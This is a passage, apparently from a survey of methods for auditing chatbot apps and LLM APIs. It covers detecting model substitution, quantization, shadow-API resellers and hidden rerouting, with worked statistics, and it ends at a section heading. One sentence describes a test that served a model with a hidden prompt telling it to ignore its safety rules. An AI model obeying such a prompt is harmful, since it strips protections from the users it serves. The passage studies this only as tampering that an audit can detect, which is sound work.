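*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a similar stand-in for ChatGPT. Its monitoring tool, AI Watchman, combines OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, with the API versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to track those components over time, but it would miss a change that OpenAI made only to the app's router or system prompt. A copy is nearly useless for detecting hidden routing or silent degradation, because the auditor can build it only from parts of the system that outsiders know about.

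### Collecting the answers

In an app audit, the accounts should have the same plan and visible settings and connect from the same region. Memory and personalization should be off unless the audit is testing them. The auditor should start a new conversation for each probe and select the model again each time, in case the app has gone back to its default.

The auditor should interleave the conditions, switching between them in random order throughout the collection period. If all the app answers come from Monday and all the API answers from Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like a difference between the app and the API. Where possible, the auditor should send both the same prompts at nearly the same time.

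Many companies forbid automated collection in their terms, and it is also technically fragile. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the ChatGPT and Gemini websites but could not submit their prompts, so they entered them by hand. Wang and colleagues found that one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software entered the text without pasting. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what chatbots remember about users, a person logged in and solved the tests meant to keep out bots before the software took over. The software checked that each message had appeared in the conversation before recording a turn. Gemini displays its answer gradually, so the software reread the page, up to five times, until two readings in a row matched. Without such checks, an auditor could mistake an incomplete answer for a weakened one.

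Auditors also need a rule for failed attempts. When an answer was still incomplete after ten minutes, Wang and colleagues' software opened a new conversation and sent the prompt again. It counted refusals as answers rather than retrying them. These rules make sense for measuring accuracy, but an auditor interested in routing should also count the timeouts. A message that goes to a slower model may be more likely to time out, and replacing the failed attempt would remove that evidence.

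Before attributing a difference to the app, the API or the account, the auditor should run a same-against-same comparison by collecting two sets of answers under identical conditions and analyzing them exactly as in the real comparison. If two sets from the same app differ as much as the app and the API do, the auditor does not yet have evidence of a difference between the app and the API. The comparison also catches mistakes in the auditor's own software and grading, which formulas for chance variation don't account for.

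Wang and colleagues checked for differences between accounts by asking GPT 5.3 Instant the same 200 questions from a social-bias benchmark through three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan, with three runs per account. The accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the highest and lowest scores were 3.2 points apart, while the app and the API were only 2.5 points apart on that benchmark in the main experiment. An auditor who had used one account for each side of a comparison could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for a real difference.

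For every probe, the auditor should log the time and time zone, account, plan, region, selected model, any model label on the answer, and how long the answer took. Ideally, the auditor should also save the complete page. Wang and colleagues did this and extracted the answers later, so if the extraction software had contained a mistake, they could have fixed it and rerun the software without collecting the answers again. A saved page may also contain a label or notice that nobody thought to look for at the time.

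The auditor should fix the analysis before sending the first probe. A dated public document can set out the claim to be tested, the number of messages, the grading rule, the planned comparisons and the reasons for excluding an answer. Refusals show why these decisions should be made in advance. When Scarso and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the pseudo-scientific claim, it refused all 15 times on the web but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Average scores can't describe that difference because the web runs produced no scores. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs, and the researchers averaged the other 14, which they acknowledge understates the model's reluctance.

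Auditors should also state in the plan when they will stop collecting answers. An auditor who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5 percent, has roughly a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. The graders should not know which answers came from the app, because people who expect an answer to be worse tend to rate it lower.

### How many messages to send

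The number of messages depends mainly on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose that the API refuses 2 percent of a set of harmless questions and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 4 percent in the app. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and asks for 80 percent power. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

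Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 0.02 and 0.04. The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 for the 5 percent false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the 80 percent power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or 1,137, and a slightly more exact version gives 1,141. The auditor needs about 1,140 messages per group, and would expect about 23 refusals in one group and 46 in the other.

Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 messages every three hours, to avoid burdening the companies and triggering their bot defenses. At that rate, 2,280 messages take about 46 hours. Going faster could also use up an account's message allowance, which in some apps causes the model switch that the test is meant to detect.

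Smaller differences take many more messages to detect. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,800 messages per group, and collecting both groups at the same rate would take more than six days. A rise from 2 to 10 percent takes only about 140 per group, which one person could collect by hand in a day.

These numbers assume that the messages are independent, so that one refusal does not make another more or less likely. Sending 114 questions ten times each breaks this assumption, because a chatbot that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. The auditor would learn much more about those 114 questions than about the population they came from. Messages from the same account can also resemble one another, which further raises the number needed. When money or time is short, sending many questions once each is usually better than sending a few questions many times.

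## Testing whether the claimed model is answering

An auditor who suspects substitution needs questions that the claimed model answers differently from its likely replacements. Researchers have developed most such tests for APIs, because companies often sell API access to models that other companies made. Researchers call one model on one company's API an endpoint. The access the tests require ranges from a single chat message to a complete copy of the model.

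### Names, style and log probabilities

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot its name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found this unreliable, as expected, since the answer depends on training and hidden instructions. Even a truthful answer rarely reveals the model's size, version or numerical precision, which a provider can change to save money.

A text classifier identifies models by their style. The auditor collects many answers from each candidate model and trains the classifier to recognize each model's vocabulary, formatting and common phrases. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried to separate models from their own quantized copies, accuracy fell to around 50 percent, no better than chance. Quantization slightly changes the probability of each word but leaves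 the style almost intact. A classifier may therefore detect when a provider substitutes another company's model, but not when it runs the right model at lower precision.

The latest version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that ordinary variation in commercial systems defeats attempts to detect quantization from log probabilities, even though these show small shifts that the text hides. Cai and colleagues had assessed these methods differently in an earlier version. Log probabilities are more useful for watching one API over time, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to do this using their averages. For verifying a model's identity, Cai and colleagues favor trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which model is running. Providers would have to install these, so an outsider can't use them without the provider's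 cooperation.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole sets of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference and to the API, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. If the API serves the claimed model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other.

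To score resemblance, the researchers lined up two answers from the first token and counted the positions where the tokens matched. Statisticians call a similarity score like this a kernel. This one is closely related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The gap between the two collections is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two API answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an API answer)

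Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" and "no", and two matching answers score 1. The reference model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, and the model behind the API does so 60 percent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two API answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an API answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If both models answered "yes" 90 percent of the time, the MMD would be zero.

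Real samples almost never give an MMD of exactly zero, so the auditor uses a permutation test to find out how large a gap chance can produce. The auditor pools the two collections, splits the answers at random into two new ones and recalculates the MMD, repeating the split perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues had five open-weight models continue passages from Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against versions of these models that were quantized or hid a watermark in their output. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, a difference few users would care about.

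APIs often return plain text without marking the tokens, so the test must compare answers character by character, and it loses some statistical power. It still detected every swap between models unless both belonged to the Llama family. It detected swaps between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 percent of the time, and a provider could save a lot of money with that substitution.

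In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models. To be lenient, they failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including every Perplexity endpoint. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed on every model. The researchers disclosed the connection and wrote that no provider had seen the results before publication.

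The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but this doesn't mean that Perplexity was serving another model. Perplexity's answers were unusually alike, which a lower temperature could also explain. A missing space can also make a model fail the test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's API, and the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test raised an alarm in only 21 percent of trials.

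### The rank-based test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor runs the claimed model locally to collect 100 answers to the same prompt, scores all 101 answers, and ranks the API's answer among the local ones.

If the API serves the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the same source as that model's own answers, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them, from lowest to highest. Similarly, a new pupil from the same population as 100 others is as likely to be the shortest as the 40th tallest. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the ranks should fall in each tenth of the scale. If another model is answering, the ranks will tend to cluster, often at the end for wording that is improbable under the claimed model.

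The auditor measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. After converting the n ranks to fractions between 0 and 1 and sorting them, the auditor compares each fraction r₍ᵢ₎ with the place it would have if the ranks were perfectly evenly spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

A large ω² is evidence against the claimed model.

The test is limited to open-weight models because the auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model to compute the score. At each point in an answer, the model can rank every possible next token from most to least probable. The auditor finds the rank of the token that actually came next, takes its logarithm, and averages over the answer. This requires the model's full list of probabilities, and commercial APIs return a few entries at most. With 100 prompts, the auditor also needs 10,000 reference answers, which are practical to generate on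 one's own hardware but tedious to buy.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anything from none to all of the answers, and averaged the rank-based test's power over that range. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, somewhat better than the MMD test in each case. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral it was 0.05, the same as guessing with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so the test is useless for detecting mild quantization of those two models.

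The test did far better, averaging 0.86 to 0.90, when the researchers kept the right model but added a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules. This sensitivity is useful to an auditor who wants to detect any tampering, but a problem for one who only wants to know which model is answering, because harmless hidden prompts can change the ranks too.

Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies raised the alarm thresholds enough to tolerate such choices. Both the rank-based test and the MMD test then had zero power to detect a 10 percent substitution with 200 short requests.

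Their own method first finds the temperature at which a local copy of the model best accounts for the whole batch of answers. It then computes, for each answer,

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

where the surprise of a token is minus its log probability. A change of settings usually shifts every answer a little, and the fitted temperature absorbs most of that shift. A substitute model leaves individual answers that remain strange. The auditor counts those with z above 3.

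Like the rank-based test, this method requires the claimed model's weights. On 26 endpoints that the researchers believed were serving the claimed model, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected a 10 percent substitution with a power of at least 0.69. But it had no power, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the claimed model's predecessor, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings.

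### Fingerprints from simple choices

For closed models, an auditor can at best buy reference answers from the model's developer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes distributional fingerprint auditing, a cheap way to use these answers to check relays, which are services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models.

The method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, a letter or a color from a short list, each model picks some options more often than others. Miao and colleagues wrote five such finite-choice probes, two in Chinese and three in English, and sent each 1,000 times to a trusted source of the claimed model. The counts of each answer are the model's fingerprint. To audit a relay, they sent each probe 50 times, or 250 requests in total. They counted answers that broke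 the rules as a separate category, because failing to follow an instruction can also help identify a model.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers to an everyday question to build a fingerprint in much the same way. It measures the distance between fingerprints, whereas Miao and colleagues calculate a p-value for each audit.

They do this by running a chi-squared test on each probe. The test takes the difference between each observed count and the count expected if both sources had the same preferences, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The auditor then has five p-values and has to turn them into one verdict. A plain average would bury one very revealing probe under four uninformative ones. The Cauchy combination test avoids this by transforming the p-values before averaging them. With J probes,

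T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

For p-values of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the tangents are about 318.31, 0.73, 0, −0.32 and −1.38. Their sum is 317.33, so their mean, T, is 63.47 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. The average of the five original p-values is 0.44, which would not have seemed unusual.

The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of probes, also gives 0.005 here. The Cauchy method is more sensitive when several probes agree. It combines five p-values of 0.01 into 0.01, whereas Bonferroni gives 0.05. For small combined p-values, the Cauchy approximation also remains fairly accurate when the probes aren't independent, as may happen if they share servers.

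However, the method has a weakness when a p-value is very close to 1. If the last p-value in the example were 0.999 instead of 0.8, its tangent would be −318.31, which would cancel the evidence from the revealing probe and raise the combined p-value to about 0.47. An auditor can prevent this by deciding in advance to treat any p-value above 0.99 as 0.99.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models from 10 families, substituting each model for each of the other 15 and running 1,000 audits on each of the 240 pairs. The average p-value was 0.5 or more when the claimed model was answering, and usually between 0.001 and 0.0001 when another model was. It was about 0.005 even in the hardest case, when Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3. For the four models whose costs they calculated, more than 99.5 percent of verdicts were right. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and the reusable fingerprint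 cost 6 to 96 cents.

These results depend on the relay using the settings the auditor requested. The researchers also tested the right model under 26 changed configurations, and false alarms multiplied. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes such as a neutral system prompt caused false alarms in up to 31 percent of audits. With DeepSeek Flash, an instruction to answer directly or in lowercase caused them in 99 or 100 percent of audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes, such as a persona or a long preamble. A chatbot app's hidden instructions are often much longer than any the researchers tested, so even an app that uses the claimed model would probably fail a comparison with a fingerprint from the API.

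### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, looked for behavior that stays the same when settings change. Most models agree on famous facts, and a model's guesses about very obscure ones change each time. Models only half know some facts in between, perhaps the year a minor museum opened. A model may give the same year every time, possibly a wrong one, and another model will often give a different year. The test measures agreement with the reference, not accuracy, so a consistent mistake is as useful as a correct answer.

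The auditor first has the reference model propose many numerical facts, then asks for each one again under different wordings and settings and discards any whose answer changes. This filtering probably accounts for much of the method's robustness. Next, the auditor puts the remaining questions to the reference model once more to measure how often it disagrees with its recorded answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate (the 99 percent Clopper–Pearson bound). Finally, the auditor sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint, which fails if it disagrees with the recorded answers more often than chance would allow for a model whose disagreement rate equals that upper limit.

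For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 probes, and the model disagreed with itself on 1.3 percent of them, or about three. The upper limit for this rate is 4.4 percent, or about ten disagreements. At that upper limit, the probability of 16 or more disagreements is 4 percent, so an endpoint fails if at least 16 of its answers differ from the model's. One reseller passed with 5.4 percent of its answers differing, and another failed with 13.4 percent.

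Among 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. That result alone is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17 percent, but 28 later trials on a larger set of models also produced no false alarms.

The researchers also compared methods under six configurations that imitate commercial products. One gave the model a customer-support role, for example, and another added retrieved documents. Each method faced 30 honest endpoints and 60 substitutions:

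| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions detected in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

LLMmap identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of questions. ZeroPrint measures how answers change when the auditor rewords a question. IRIS uses biased random choices, much as Miao and colleagues do.

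The comparison is somewhat unfair to model equality testing, which assumes that both sides use the same settings. An alarm after a change to the system prompt is correct, because the answers do come from a different distribution. But outsiders can seldom find out a provider's settings, and a test that then raises an alarm for nearly every honest provider is useless for identifying the model. Fang and colleagues chose the conditions and tested their own method, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

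In an audit of real relays, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models, and two of those were close to the threshold. Of the seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the cheaper version failed on five and the more expensive version failed on one. Substituting cheaper models would explain this pattern well, although the researchers caution that a failure shows only that an endpoint is inconsistent with the reference.

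Even with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, an audit cost about 67 cents. Creating the probes for six leading models cost $7.07 in total. However, because the filtering keeps probes that tolerate changes in how a provider runs a model, those probes are also likely to miss mild quantization.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

The most worrying results so far come from services that have no official connection with the companies whose models they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs. These services offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell access, often at a discount, and don't document where the answers come from. The researchers started from the published code of papers at two leading conferences and found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer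 review.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth. Each advertised the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints. The researchers used LLMmap to find the closest match for each endpoint in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it. On two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

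To test LLMmap's reliability, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At those rates, 24 honest endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven alarms. Model equality testing, their second method, missed about 19 percent of substitutions in the same trial.

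Four of the eleven mismatches don't look like fraud. In these, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model: GPT-4o for GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 for GPT-5 mini and, twice, Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reseller trying to cut costs would be unlikely to make these substitutions. LLMmap may have confused similar models, or a reseller may have been careless about versions. The other seven are more suspicious, and include two endpoints advertised as the reasoning version of DeepSeek that appeared to serve the chat version, which is cheaper to run.

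Passing the identity check didn't guarantee good performance, either. All three resellers passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each got about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84 percent through Google's API. The cause is unknown. The resellers may have been serving the right model with its reasoning cut back, or a substitute that LLMmap couldn't distinguish from it.

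The 45.83 percent figure doesn't estimate the share of all resold access that is fake. Zhang and colleagues chose the three services because they were popular, publicly accessible and sold all the models in the study, and they decline to generalize to the other 14. The 24 endpoints also aren't independent, since one dishonest operator can account for several failures. The figure is even less informative about OpenAI's or Anthropic's own apps, which involve no reseller. It is still a good reason for researchers to avoid these services, because a paper that attributes its results to GPT-5 may have tested GLM-4-9B instead.

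### What carries over to closed chatbot apps

None of these studies proves that a test can identify the model behind an ordinary consumer app. Auditors can't use the rank-based test or API-TAIL on closed models, because they don't have the weights. Model equality testing and finite-choice probes need only text, but if the reference comes from the API, the app's hidden instructions will probably make them report a difference even if the model is the same. They are better suited to comparing the app with itself, on another date or through another account, though they can't show what caused a difference. At the pace Wang and colleagues used in their comparison of apps and APIs, 250 probes would take about five hours.

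KBF is the most promising method for checking an app against its maker's API, since it held up under role prompts and retrieved documents. It is also practical, because up to ten questions fit in one message and 224 questions need only about 25 messages. The auditor would have to turn off web search, which could replace the model's habitual wrong answer with the right one. Preparing probes for several of the company's models would also help. If the app's answers disagree with GPT-6 Sol's and closely match GPT-5.6 Luna's, substitution is a much better explanation than if they match no other model's. KBF can't detect a replacement that the company makes in both the app and the API.

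All these tests are less likely to detect a router that diverts only a few messages. A provider can also evade them by recognizing the probes and sending those to the claimed model.

| Method | Access and reference | Approximate cost | Detects | Misses or confuses | Closed apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity question | Any chat; no reference | One message | Careless substitution | Size, version, quantization, a false name in the system prompt | Possible, but proves almost nothing |
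| Text classifier, as tested by Cai and colleagues | Text; many known answers from each candidate | Many answers | Clearly different models | Quantized copies | Crude swaps at best |
| Log probabilities | An API that reports them; a trusted copy | Very few tokens | Small changes over time | Confuses ordinary variation with substitution | No |
| Model equality testing, Gao and colleagues | Text; reference with the same settings | 250 answers, under 1 dollar | Other models, much quantization, changed settings | Cannot tell these causes apart; weaker on close relatives | Only app against app |
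| Rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues | Text; local weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones | Other models, hidden prompts, some 4-bit copies | Some 8-bit copies | No |
| *API-TAIL* | Text; local weights | 200 answers, under 16 cents, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | Other models, even in part of the traffic | Some earlier versions of the same model | No |
| Finite-choice probes, Miao and colleagues | Text; official API or own copy | 250 answers, up to 5 cents, plus up to 96 cents for the fingerprint | Full substitution, even within a family | False alarms when prompts or settings change | Only app against app |
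| LLMmap, as used by Zhang and colleagues | Text; database of known models | A few questions, after building the database | Likely identity of the substitute | Close relatives; models not in the database | Doubtful, because role prompts cause false alarms |
| KBF, Fang and colleagues | Text; official API | Up to 67 cents, plus about 1 dollar per model to create probes | Substitution despite changed prompts and settings | Probably mild quantization | Most promising, but untested on consumer apps |

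## Estimating how many messages are rerouted and why

If a router diverts one message in ten, nine answers in ten still come from the model the user chose. The auditor then has a blend of two models' answers and has to work out the proportions. Suppose the router sends each message to a substitute with probability ρ, the routed share, and otherwise to the claimed model. For any answer y to a prompt x,

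P_observed(y | x) = (1 − ρ) × P_claimed(y | x) + ρ × P_substitute(y | x)

Statisticians call this a mixture model. In an invented example, an auditor asks a chatbot to pick a number from 1 to 10. The claimed model picks 7 in 40 percent of its answers, and the substitute in 10 percent. Each percentage point of rerouting lowers the expected share of 7s by 0.3 points, from 40 percent with no rerouting to 10 percent with complete rerouting.

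### Why occasional rerouting is hard to detect

The number of messages an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so halving the routed share roughly quadruples that number. The figures below are for the number-picking example, with 80 percent power, a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and an auditor who knows exactly how often the claimed model gives each number.

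| Routed share | Answers of "7" | Messages needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 16 |
| 20% | 34% | 510 |
| 10% | 37% | 2,070 |
| 5% | 38.5% | 8,330 |

Model equality testing has the same problem, because its MMD score shrinks with the square of the routed share. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the MMD was 0.18 when the provider substituted every answer. If it substituted only 20 percent, the MMD would be 0.0072, which chance can easily produce in a small sample.

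Cai and colleagues saw this when they mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with those from 8-bit quantized copies of the same models. When the copies supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. This is close to a worst case, since a quantized copy is about the hardest substitute to recognize.

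An auditor can do better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the claimed model almost never would. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such an answer a tell. If the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in m messages is

1 − (1 − ρq)ᵐ

If half of the substitute model's answers are tells and 10 percent of messages are rerouted, an auditor who sends 59 messages has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one tell. If 5 percent are rerouted, the auditor needs 119 messages, about twice as many rather than four times. But if the auditor treats a single tell as evidence of rerouting, the claimed model must produce tells in fewer than about one in 1,200 answers, or the 59-message test will wrongly flag too many honest providers.

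IRIS looks for model-specific patterns in random numbers and strings. The researchers tested it by blending stored answers from pairs of 17 commercial models in known proportions. For a typical pair, a blended batch looked more suspicious than an honest one 95 percent of the time with roughly 64 messages when 5 percent of the answers came from the second model, 32 at 10 percent, 16 at 20 percent and 8 at 40 percent. Comparing two batches this way is easier than judging one provider at a fixed false-alarm rate. When the researchers set such a rate in advance and used 80 messages, IRIS detected an average of 85 percent of blended batches at a 30 percent share, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest trials. This result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mainly closely related models and models without distinctive patterns.

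*API-TAIL* also looks for individually strange answers. Its results show how much depends on the substitute. The claimed model here was Qwen3.8-27B, and each audit used 200 short requests:

| Substitute | Power at 5% routed | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

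Detection also depends on how a company runs the substitute model. With longer answers and ordinary user settings, the method detected a 25 percent share of the previous Qwen version 98 percent of the time when one provider served it, but still only 7 percent of the time when the developer's own platform did.

Fang and colleagues tested partial rerouting with the half-remembered facts of KBF. They put up to ten questions in each message and assumed that the router chose one model for the whole message. Under that assumption, ten answers in one message provide little more information about the routed share than one answer does. The researchers therefore counted each message as a single observation, because counting every answer separately would make an auditor far too confident in the estimate.

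Researchers used archived answers from eight pairs of models to simulate an audit that asks every question twice. The audit had a 95 percent chance of detecting rerouting once the provider sent 15 to 34 percent of messages to a budget model, depending on the case, or 22 to 55 percent to a model of the same class. Asking each question only once raised these thresholds, in the hardest case from 55 to 75 percent. A provider that rerouted 10 percent of messages would probably have passed most of these audits.

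### Calculating the routed share

When the auditor knows both models' habits, the mixture equation gives the routed share directly. Suppose the system in the number-picking example answers "7" in 85 of 250 separate conversations, or 34 percent:

ρ = (0.40 − 0.34) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.20

The estimate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 250) / (0.40 − 0.10) ≈ 0.20

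The interval is therefore about 0 to 40 percent. The auditor can't be confident that any rerouting is happening, even though the best guess is one message in five. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points takes about 3,800 messages, or roughly 76 hours at the pace Wang and colleagues used in apps. Using a better probe is usually more practical than sending that many messages. If the claimed model gave some answer 95 percent of the time and the substitute gave it 5 percent of the time, about 340 messages would be enough for the same margin.

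The margin covers chance variation in the system's answers but not error in the reference, which can be worse. If the app's hidden instructions lower how often the claimed model picks 7 from 40 to 34 percent, the calculation gives a routed share of 20 percent even when the true share is zero. Sending more messages would narrow the margin without correcting this error.

Fang and colleagues found a real case of this when they sent IRIS's probes to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five hosts. Of the 64 answers from one host, Amazon Bedrock, 10 (16 percent) contained tells, compared with an expected 5 percent, and IRIS rejected the host. IRIS's formula for the smallest possible routed share gives 11 percent for these numbers, but the researchers treated the result as a false alarm caused by ordinary differences between hosts.

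Chance can also push the estimate below 0 or above 100 percent. Researchers usually cut it off at those limits, which creates a small bias. With 250 messages and no rerouting, the number-picking estimate would average about 4 percent, because the cutoff raises negative estimates to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. An auditor who averages results from many accounts should use the uncut estimates.

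### When the substitute is one of several candidates

The auditor cannot identify the substitute model from the frequency of one answer. Suppose 7 makes up 40 percent of the claimed model's answers, 10 percent of model A's and 25 percent of model B's. If 7 makes up 34 percent of the system's answers, A could be answering 20 percent of messages or B could be answering 40 percent. The auditor needs to use the other answers too. Suppose 3 makes up 10 percent of the claimed model's answers and of B's, but 40 percent of A's, and the system picks it 40 times in 250. The expected count is 40 if A answers 20 percent of messages, but 25 if B answers any share of them.

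Maximum likelihood estimation turns this comparison into a general method. For each candidate s and each possible share ρ, Miao and colleagues calculate

ℓ(s, ρ) = Σⱼ Σ_z nⱼ(z) × log[(1 − ρ) × P_claimed,ⱼ(z) + ρ × P_s,ⱼ(z)]

where nⱼ(z) is the number of times the system gave answer z to probe j. The result is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, apart from a constant. The auditor finds the best share for each candidate and then chooses the candidate with the highest score. In the example, B fits best at a share of 24 percent, but the observed counts are about 75 times more probable with a 20 percent share of A.

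If the company has announced which model handles its fallbacks, the auditor tests only that model. Miao and colleagues suggest using the method this way to check a company's stated fallback policy. For example, an auditor could compare the estimated share of rerouted messages with the company's claim that it falls back only when its servers are overloaded.

The researchers simulated mixed answers from 240 ordered pairs of models. The estimator had no information about which substitute they used. Errors were largest when the true share was 50 percent. At that share, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 messages spread over five probes, 3 points with 1,000 messages, and less than 2 points with 2,500. These figures are optimistic for a real audit because the researchers drew the simulated answers from the same stored fingerprints that the estimator used as its reference.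 No hidden instructions or changed settings could make that reference inaccurate.

KBF's estimate compares rates of disagreement instead. Suppose the claimed model's answers differ from its own recorded answers 4 percent of the time, the suspect system's differ from them 16 percent of the time, and a candidate substitute's 64 percent. The suspect system's rate is 12 points above the claimed model's and the substitute's is 60 points above, so the estimated share of rerouted messages is 12/60, or 20 percent. For another candidate at 34 percent, the estimate would be 40 percent. Fang and colleagues report the lowest and highest estimates among the candidates as a range. They warn that this range is not a confidence interval, because it reflects only uncertainty about which candidate is answering, and that it means little if the real substitute isn't among the candidates.

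An auditor with no candidate for the substitute model can still estimate the minimum share of messages that are rerouted. If the claimed model picks 7 in 40 percent of its replies and the service does so in only 34 percent, at least 15 percent of messages are rerouted. That minimum assumes the substitute never picks 7, and the share would have to be larger if it sometimes did. Auditors usually have no candidate when a provider silently degrades a model, because outsiders have no separate copy of the weakened version to compare.

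### When routing depends on the message

All these calculations assume that every message has the same chance of being rerouted. A safety router violates that assumption by design, because whether it diverts a message depends on the content. An auditor who sends 4,000 requests to pick a number may correctly estimate that none of these requests are rerouted, but learn nothing about how the router treats a message about grief.

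The mixture equation can allow for this by replacing ρ with ρ(x), a share that depends on the prompt. The overall share is then the average of ρ(x), weighted by how often people send each kind of message. If 5 percent of all messages are emotional and a router diverts 40 percent of those and no others, the overall share is 2 percent. An audit using number probes would give an estimate of 0 percent, and one using emotional prompts would give 40 percent. Both estimates would be correct for the prompts tested but not for the service as a whole.

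Company statistics need the same care. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of Fable sessions. A session can contain many messages, so the share of messages rerouted can be much lower than the share of sessions with a fallback. For example, if all sessions were equally long, 5 percent had a fallback, and one message in 20 was rerouted in each of those, only 0.25 percent of all messages would be rerouted. The overall figure also hides differences between users. Interconnects describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive, so a biology student could easily see fallbacks far more often than a novelist.

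Fang and colleagues list server load, the account and the time of the request as things a router might use besides the message's content. An audit run at three in the morning may therefore miss rerouting that happens only at busy hours, even if every probe imitates an ordinary message well.

### Testing triggers with matched prompts

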